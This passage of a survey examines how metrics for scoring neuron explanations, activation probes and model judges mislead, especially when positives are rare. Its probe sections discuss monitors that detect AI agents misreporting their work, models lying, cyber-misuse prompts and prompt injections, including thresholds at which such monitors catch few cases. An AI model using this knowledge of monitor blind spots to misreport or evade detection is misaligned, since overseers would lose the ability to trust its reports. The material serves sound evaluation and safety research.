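| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fail |
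| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% | fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 67% | 49% | 44% | fail |

Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting each column's mean. Spearman correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the values.

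Precision's 46% is what chance would produce, because deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average. On real neurons, it therefore falls about as often as it rises. On a simulated neuron, precision starts at 1 and stays at 1.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC fail the extra-labels test only because the activations are treated as the truth. If the labels are treated as the truth, both metrics fail the missing-labels test instead. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy passes both tests on simulated neurons. F1, IoU and correlation have the same value either way.

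The pass rule applies to averages, which hide some weak results. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, F1 and IoU succeeded in the missing-labels test only 57% of the time, and AUPRC 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 97% in every setting.

### Why rare activation causes most failures

Suppose someone adds 994 photographs without animals to the six images of the "pets" example. The explanation "animal" is as wrong as before, since the neuron is still inactive on half the images that fit it, and IoU stays at 0.50. But balanced accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.998, because the neuron is now inactive on 997 images and only three of them are false positives.

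The same thing happens in the extra-labels test. Suppose a simulated neuron is active on a share φ of inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels creates false positives on another share φ, so accuracy drops by φ. The false positive rate becomes φ / (1 − φ), and balanced accuracy drops by half of that. F1 drops from 1 to 2φ / (2φ + φ) = 2/3, regardless of φ. The next table shows the drops at four activation frequencies, with correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

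| Metric | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Balanced accuracy gets 60% because it reaches the 0.001 threshold at three of the five simulated frequencies and falls short at the two lowest.

The real neurons follow the same pattern. Each bird feature appears in at least 5% of the images, and balanced accuracy succeeded on all of those units in the extra-labels test. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, each class covers about 0.1% of the images. Balanced accuracy succeeded 24% of the time on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, and less than 10% of the time on GPT-2's output neurons. Many sparse autoencoder units activate even more rarely, because their training rewards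 rare activation.

The earlier result that balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. In the extra-labels test, the number of wrong labels is tied to the number of right ones, so the false positive rate falls as the concept gets rarer. Using this test therefore means taking a view about which errors matter. Someone who reads that a unit responds to dogs will expect the next dog to activate it, and will be misled if only half of them do, however many non-dogs the explanation correctly excludes. For model judges, which are used to compare violation rates, Collot and colleagues give the opposite advice and recommend balanced accuracy.

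### Sampling as a hidden change of metric

Labelling every input is expensive, so researchers usually score an explanation on a sample. In top-and-random sampling, half the sample comes from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and half is chosen at random from all inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Although the formula was unchanged, correlation's success rate in the extra-labels test fell from nearly 100% to 60% on real neurons and 44% on simulated ones.

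A short calculation shows why. The extra labels fall on inputs that do not activate the neuron, so the 25 top inputs contain none of them. Any evidence that the explanation is too broad has to come from the 25 random inputs. If the neuron is active on a share φ of inputs, each random input has a probability φ of carrying an extra label, and the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − φ)²⁵.

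The chance that the sample contains at least one extra label depends on φ, the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. It is 93% when φ is 10%, 22% when it is 1%, 2.5% when it is 0.1% and 0.25% when it is 0.01%. The success rates in the simulation were 92.8%, 22.6%, 2.7% and 0.1%. One extra label among the 50 inputs would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.96, but the sample almost never contains one when the neuron is rarely active. For a neuron that is active on 0.1% of inputs, a researcher would need about 2,300 random inputs for a 90% chance of including an extra label.

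Without those labels, correlation mostly measures whether the strongest activations fit the explanation, which is close to measuring recall. Readers cannot tell this from a paper that reports only "correlation".

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made influential use of top-and-random scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to run the simulations, which they scored by correlation. Most explanations scored poorly. Bau Lab's notes on the work, *Automated Interpretability*, give an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons of one layer. But about 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that each explanation accounted for most of its neuron's behavior when the neuron was most active.

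Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of those 1,700 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. To look for explanations that were too broad, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. To look for explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether each string fit. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

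Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sample used for the original score, which consisted of five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and the explanation "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though its precision is 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of both years.

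Huang and colleagues changed the formula, the sample and the source of the labels together, so this comparison is not strictly a reversal. They also counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed to explain only the strongest activations, which may account for part of the low recall. The later test by Oikarinen and colleagues is better evidence about sampling because it changes only the sample.

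EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source interpretability tools, illustrates the same bias with a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only the word "stop", a simulator can predict activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

Researchers can oversample the top inputs if they correct for it. Importance sampling does this by weighting each input in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the result estimates the correlation over the whole dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used this technique in what it describes as the first crowdsourced study to score neuron explanations by correlation. The sampling cut the labelling cost by a factor of about 30, and other savings helped bring the study's cost down from $108,000 to $720. Weighting removes the bias on average, but it cannot reveal errors on inputs that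 were not sampled, so 25 random inputs would still be too few for a rare unit.

### Neurons with known functions

Tests with damaged labels show whether a metric scores the right explanation above a worse version of it. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether a metric scores the right explanation above many other candidates. They used units whose function is known, mainly the output neurons of classifiers, each trained to detect one class. They scored every neuron against every candidate concept, ranked all the pairs together and calculated the ranking's AUPRC, with the correct pairs as positives. The result is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 if the scores are random.

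The caption of the main results gives eight settings, but the paper describes ten, and averaging all ten reproduces the printed numbers. Two of the ten settings, which use the same ImageNet classifier, also appear in the next table.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, classes only | ImageNet, classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
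| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two ImageNet columns show that a metric's score can depend heavily on the list of candidates. None of the 1,000 classes is a broader version of another, so even recall is almost perfect. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron, recall dropped to 0.08, because a category that contains the right class has the same recall as the class itself. A test using only the separate classes would have missed this problem.

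Spearman correlation does badly because a neuron that rarely activates is almost inactive on nearly all inputs. The correlation therefore depends mostly on how those inputs are ranked, even though their activations barely differ.

Some metrics that passed the first tests have averages close to those of metrics that failed. F1 averaged only 0.01 higher than precision and 0.02 higher than balanced accuracy. On the output neurons of GPT-2 small, where the candidates are single tokens, balanced accuracy and recall (both 0.98) beat F1 (0.96). Correlation had the highest average and came first or tied for first in five of the ten settings.

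### Objections to the tests

The test on known neurons uses AUPRC to evaluate the metrics, and AUPRC is also one of those metrics. Despite this apparent circularity, AUPRC did not come out best, and its two uses differ: as a metric it is applied to rankings of inputs, and as the evaluation measure it is applied to rankings of neuron-concept pairs. The choice of evaluation measure does affect how large the differences between metrics look. Suppose 1,000 pairs are correct and 999,000 are incorrect, and 1,000 of the incorrect pairs rank above all the correct ones. This ranking has an AUROC of 0.999 but an AUPRC of about 0.31. If the test had used AUROC to evaluate the metrics, many would have seemed nearly perfect.

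Because the pairs are pooled, a metric can also rank the right explanation first for every neuron and still get a low AUPRC, if its scores are generally higher for some neurons than for others. This would not matter to someone who only wants the best explanation for each neuron.

Some of the failures also depend on the 0.001 threshold. In the extra-labels version of a follow-up experiment on the ImageNet classifier's output neurons, balanced accuracy succeeded in 23% of cases with that threshold, almost 100% with 0.0001, and 4% with 0.01. F1 succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases at all three thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that lowering the threshold only makes the failure start at a lower activation frequency. For any threshold, balanced accuracy drops by less than the threshold when the activation frequency is low enough, whereas F1 for a perfectly matched neuron always drops by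 a third.

A tiny drop is useful only if the score has little noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's explanation score five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. A drop of 0.0005 would be far too small to detect. But a score that uses labels for hundreds of thousands of inputs is much less noisy, so a researcher who has that many labels could rely on a smaller difference.

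Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Cosine similarity passes both, but when they added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, its result in the test on known neurons fell from 0.90 to 0.04. No other metric's result changed. They prefer correlation because adding a constant doesn't change what a neuron responds to.

The reference labels are another reason for caution, because they give IoU and F1 an advantage in the two hidden-layer settings. Nobody knows the true function of a hidden neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as correct in those settings.

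Real explanations may also go wrong in less random ways, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of how words relate in meaning. They call the results "essentially identical", and the same metrics did pass, but some success rates rose sharply. Balanced accuracy went from succeeding on none of the neurons to 65% of them, and AUROC went from 17% to 52%. A broader category often contains far more than twice as many images as the original class, which makes the error easier to detect.

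### Explanations of random networks

An explanation can match a unit's activations well and still reveal little about what the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with ones trained on copies of those models with random parameters. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the input for a word differed each time it appeared.

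Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by AUROC in the fuzzing task. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was larger in small models, and they note that an earlier study of one-layer networks also found a clear difference.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find units that respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", and those are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had units that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate explanations.

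This is a different problem from the one that the label tests expose. AUROC fails the extra-labels test, so part of the overlap could come from broad explanations that score too well. But if a unit in a random network responds only to "papers", then "papers" is the correct explanation and should get a high score from any agreement metric. A high average therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they recommend random baselines as a routine check.

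Chen reports that van der Ben and colleagues later also got similar scores from trained and random networks, and from autoencoders with random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, the direction that each unit contributes to the output had to stay close to its random starting point. Explanations of this autoencoder's units had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, on test sets with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per unit.

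That version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to the start. The part of the autoencoder that determines when each unit activates was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze that part at random values, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. The explanation score therefore detects a large loss of learning. It is less useful for small differences, because 0.02 is only just above the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary for a similar score on another autoencoder.

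### Harder negatives

Several scoring methods from 2026 keep a familiar formula but change the inactive examples. Random ones are too easy because they rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. For example, if a unit is active on 0.1% of passages, its explanation might fit twice as many passages as it should. The chance that at least one of 50 random inactive passages fits that explanation is only about 5%.

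*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) observes that one explanation may describe many units equally well. Its "discrimination scoring" therefore chooses negative passages using the units whose activations overlap most with the target unit's. A language model rates how well the explanation fits each passage, and the score is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive passage gets the higher rating. Apart from ties, this score is an AUROC with difficult negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports AUROC twice, once with random inactive examples as negatives and once with examples on which a similar unit is active.

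Harder negatives can restore much of the sensitivity that balanced accuracy and AUROC lose when activation is rare. If a broad explanation wrongly fits half of the harder negatives, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, however rarely the unit activates in ordinary text. But the score depends on which neighbouring units the researcher chose, so the same explanation can score differently in a different autoencoder. The test will also miss errors on text that activates none of those neighbours.

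Changing only the formula does less to catch explanations that are too broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of recall and specificity on four active and four inactive passages. An explanation that fits everything scores 0, compared with 0.5 under balanced accuracy. But an explanation only twice as broad as it should be will usually keep a perfect score if the four inactive passages are chosen at random.

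The way researchers build the examples can also reveal the correct answers. In the stored fuzzing runs that Chen examined, each active passage is a window of 17 tokens centred on the unit's strongest activation, so the ninth token is marked. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scores 0.979 without using the explanation. This method still scores 0.880 when the marks in the inactive passages are in random positions.

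## Experiments that score the same probe in several ways

The choice and number of negatives matter as much for probes as for explanations. Researchers who want to detect deception usually collect similar numbers of deceptive and honest responses, because a random sample of ordinary responses might contain no deception. A probe can do very well on such a test set and still raise mostly false alarms in use, where deception is rarer.

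### Precision when positives are rare

On a test set of 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, a probe with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 9,500 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only one input in 10,000 is positive, a million inputs contain 100 positives. The probe catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 0.94%.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
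|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 49% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.94% | 105 |

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same in every row. It is at least 0.94, because recall is at least 95% at every false positive rate above 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct at the lowest base rate, the probe would have to flag only about one negative in 10,500. A test set with a few hundred negatives is too small to measure a rate that low.

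*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical competition built around this problem, in which eleven teams tried to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The organizers resampled the images to give 100 normal ones for each abnormal one, and measured precision at 90% recall as well as AUROC and AUPRC. In the development round, one team had an AUROC of 0.78 and a precision of 0.01, about what it would have got by flagging every image. Another had an AUROC of 0.83 and a precision of 0.015. On the "full dataset" its AUROC was about the same, at 0.82, but its precision was 0.163, probably because about 9% of the images were abnormal before resampling.

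### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, including rates like 30%, which would flag more of a chatbot's traffic than anyone could review. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a probe can have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting recall at the threshold that 1% of negatives exceed.

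Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, used both AUROC and detection rates at fixed false positive rates to score probes that detect when an AI agent misreports its own work. They ran agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, had a language model check the agents' reports against the record of what happened, and trained probes on the activations of an open model that read the transcripts. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

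The two metrics can also rank probes differently. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request before it writes anything. Gao trained one version to do well only at false positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the original's (0.918 vs. 0.934), but at the threshold chosen for a 10% limit on false positives, it had higher recall (81% vs. 78%) and a lower false positive rate (6.7% vs. 8.7%). Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

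Gao's most striking example comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a malicious instruction. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget and four at the threshold for 10%. A probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught two cases at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold. Gao computed the first AUROC over single attempts and the second over groups of ten, so this is not strictly a reversal. The last-token probe also exceeded its 10% budget, with false alarms in 18.7% of cases, while the average-activation probe raised none.

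### What counts as one false alarm

An agent may take many steps in a task, and each is a chance for a false alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per step becomes 40% per task after 10 steps and 64% after 20, if the alarms are independent. Without that assumption, the rate after 10 steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues measure recall per run but the false positive rate per turn, and their runs average 16 turns. A 1% rate per turn could therefore mean false alarms in up to 16% of honest 16-turn runs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds on whole sessions instead, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

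Setting a strict threshold also takes many negatives. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among *m* independent negatives. Its true false positive rate exceeds α if none of the *m* comes from the highest-scoring share α of all negatives, which happens with probability (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping that probability at or below 5% requires 29 negatives for a 10% false positive rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's experiments, with an agent that used a web browser, had 23 negatives, too few even for a 10% rate.

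Having enough negatives to set a threshold does not help if they differ from the ones the probe is later applied to. In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao set the 10% threshold on 100 cases, and the last-token probe then raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

### Weighting the errors

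Researchers can also combine the two kinds of error into one number with explicit weights. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in its Gemini models. The probe they selected flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and misses 8.6% of short attack prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The probe may still be useful, because a language model can check the uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of prompts to a language model lowered the overall error. These rates come from test sets, so they do not show how many prompts the deployed probes flag.

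Kramár and colleagues rank probes by a weighted average of nine error rates. They state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. However, their reported test errors match weights of 50, 2 and 2, and the difference is enough to reverse a ranking.

| | Standard attention probe | Variant using the highest-scoring tokens |
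|---|---|---|
| Long attack prompts missed | 88% | 0% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0% | 6.5% |
| Printed test error | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Error with the stated weights | 7.3% | 5.1% |

The last row is calculated from the reported error rates. The attention probe looks better if a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much as a missed attack, and worse if it counts ten times as much.

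### Training with a handful of positives

A developer who catches a model misbehaving may have only a few examples of the misbehavior to train a probe on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim tested whether it is better to train on thousands of negatives or to keep the two classes equal in size.

They trained 13 kinds of probe. Twelve combined one of three designs with one of four ways of merging the activations of different tokens. The designs were a linear probe, a linear probe on 1,024 sparse autoencoder units, and a probe that compares an input with the average positive and the average negative. The thirteenth kind was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

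One task was to recognize spam in the Enron emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. A collection of spam text messages served as a test on unfamiliar data. The other task used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples on which the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would not simply detect ignorance. Imbalanced training used 1,750 negatives for the emails and 340 for MASK, but the test sets were balanced.

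The next table gives the average change from balanced to imbalanced training for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
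| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With up to ten positives, imbalanced training on the text messages is better by AUROC but worse by recall. The differences are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the results on this dataset inconclusive. When positives are scarce, which of the other two tasks gains more from extra negatives also depends on the metric.

The ranking of probe types may also depend on the metric. Tyagi and Heimersheim observe that attention probes have a lower AUROC on the emails after imbalanced training but often reach high recall after balanced training. Both the training set and the metric differ in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the text-message result. They also chose the five probes in the table by AUROC, so they could have left out a type that did well only at strict thresholds.

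They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance fell when the synthetic examples outnumbered the real ones by ten or twenty to one.

The word "reliable" in the title needs to be read with some care. If one input in 10,000 were positive, a probe with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of only about 1%.

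### Noise from few positives in the test set

Probe scores are also noisy when the test set contains few positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios, from 99:1 to 1:99. AUROC averaged 0.5 throughout, but its average upward deviation reached about 0.25, so a lucky run could score around 0.75. This deviation was at most about 0.10 for AUPRC and usually less than 0.05 for F1 and a rescaled correlation.

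A deviation of 0.25 is what one would expect from a test set with a single positive. Random scores put that positive anywhere in the ranking with equal probability, so AUROC is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the values above 0.5 average 0.75. The number of positives therefore matters more than the ratio. For P positives and N negatives without ties, the standard deviation of a random scorer's AUROC is

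√[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)].

When 1% of examples are positive, the AUROC of a probe that scores at random has a standard deviation of 0.29 with one positive, 0.09 with ten and 0.03 with 100. An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence with one positive and almost impossible to get by luck with 100. Zhang and colleagues had 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05, so luck cannot explain their AUROC of 0.979.

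F1 stays steady in this experiment partly because its values are small. If a random classifier flags half of 100 items, only one of which is positive, its F1 is 0 if it misses the positive and about 0.04 if it catches it.

Recall at a strict threshold is noisier than a high AUROC. At 95% confidence, seven detections out of 37 are compatible with a true recall between about 9% and 34%, and Gao's zero out of 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 8%. The threshold adds more noise because, with 300 negatives, a 1% false positive rate depends on the three highest-scoring ones.

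### Reporting choices in lie and error detection

Some studies report recall at a fixed score threshold rather than at a fixed false positive rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie told by the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. It reports AUROC and also the recall when a probe flags every response it gives a deception probability above 0.5.

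AUROC is often a poor guide to recall. One simple probe scores responses along the line between the average truthful activation and the average deceptive one. On lies about the model itself, it had an AUROC of 0.44 and a recall of 0.90 at one layer. AUROC is never less than recall times specificity, so the probe must also have flagged at least half of the truthful responses. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and a recall of 0.00 at another layer. Lies tended to score higher than truthful answers there, but they all fell below the threshold of 0.5.

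A recall of 0.90 therefore means little without the false positive rate. Truth2D, a probe designed to separate truth from the wording of a sentence, had the highest average AUROC (0.48) of the six methods trained on other data but the second-lowest recall (0.37).

The scores of these probes also depend heavily on the test data. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported near-perfect detection with a probe that reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. On the four new datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.41. When Moustafa and colleagues instead trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93.

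An AUROC far below 0.5 can still indicate that the activations contain the relevant information. A logistic probe scored 0.14 on lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge, and reversing its scores would give 0.86. But someone monitoring a model would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse the scores. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that they had reversed for empirical reasons. That probe contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" in the opposite direction from what a reader would expect.

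*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, by Eric Yeats and colleagues, divides AUPRC by the base rate so that a random probe scores 1 for every language model. Most of its probes for incorrect tool calls had an AUROC above 0.80 and a normalized AUPRC above 3.5. At 90% recall, the false positive rate was about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% for models with around 8 billion. If a tenth of tool calls are wrong, a rate of 34% means more than three quarters of alarms are false.

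Dividing AUPRC by the base rate gives a random probe the same score for every model, but a perfect probe still scores one divided by the base rate. A perfect probe would score 11.4 for the most accurate model in the study, which gets 8.8% of its calls wrong, and 6.1 for a model that gets 16.4% wrong. The average maximum is about 9.2 for the 70-billion-parameter models and 6.9 for the smaller ones. The larger models' lead of about 2 in normalized AUPRC may therefore come partly from their lower error rates. Their lead of 0.06 in AUROC does not have this problem.

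### AUROC or AUPRC?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare, usually arguing that false alarms barely lower AUROC when there are many negatives. Hermary and colleagues describe this weakness, which also made AUROC do badly in the extra-labels test for neuron explanations. AUPRC reacts more strongly to false alarms, because 1,000 extra ones sharply reduce precision when there are only 100 positives.

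In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that class imbalance is a reason to prefer AUPRC over AUROC. They searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make it.

Their mathematical argument starts from two formulas. Let t be the score of a random positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and F(t) the share of all items that do. With a base rate of φ,

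AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − φ) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)].

The second formula divides each false positive rate by the share of items flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower the score the most, whereas AUROC weights mistakes equally throughout the ranking.

Suppose a probe ranks ten items and the two positives come second and last. Its AUROC is 0.44 and its AUPRC is 0.35. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC to 0.50, but AUPRC rises to 0.60 if the higher positive moves and only to 0.36 if the lower one does. The metrics can also disagree about which of two rankings is better. Positives in places 1 and 10 give a higher AUPRC than positives in places 2 and 6 (0.60 vs. 0.42) but a lower AUROC (0.50 vs. 0.69).

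McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular application in mind, and for applications where misses are especially harmful, since users will then set a low threshold. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules.

They also object to AUPRC on grounds of fairness. They prove that, if the scores for a low-prevalence group are well calibrated and positives in that group are rare enough, the correction that most improves AUPRC will involve only the other group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly helped the group with more positives, and in one version it worsened the ranking for the other group. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. The same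 could happen with a monitor that looks for several kinds of misbehaviour. Of the 39 deceptive runs that Zhang and colleagues used to test their combined detector, 37 contained false claims, so AUPRC might favour a detector that detects false claims well but misses rarer forms of deception.

Neither recommendation fully suits safety monitoring. A missed attack can do serious harm, which favours AUROC, but a low threshold would produce far more alarms than anyone could review. Recall at a false positive rate that reviewers can handle measures what the operator needs more directly than AUROC or AUPRC. AUPRC also loses much of its advantage on a balanced test set, where the probe in the first example has a precision of 99%. A researcher who wants AUPRC to reflect deployment has to weight the negatives to match the expected base rate.

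McDermott and colleagues reply to the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high by arguing that a metric's level does not matter for comparing models, only whether it rises with the right improvements. AUROC did not do this for Gao's refusal probes, where the probe with the higher AUROC did worse on both recall and false alarms at the 10% budget.

### Control tasks

Researchers learned well before the current work on monitoring that a high probe score needs a baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn a task itself rather than reveal what a model represents. They proposed training a second probe of the same type on a control task with random labels. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing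 which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy on the real task minus the second probe's accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging, although the two had similar accuracy. Accuracy alone would have given little reason to prefer either.

The method assumes that the model's activations do not help with the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this. Its probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. One explanation is that activations carry information about which word the model is reading, and therefore about a tag that depends only on the word.

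Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position but removes any other advantage. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

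## Re-scored comparisons of model judges with people

Much of the early case for model judges relied on the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported agreement of more than 80% in both cases. Those figures exclude ties, and including them often changes whether GPT-4's agreement with people is higher or lower than people's agreement with one another.

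### Ties in MT-Bench

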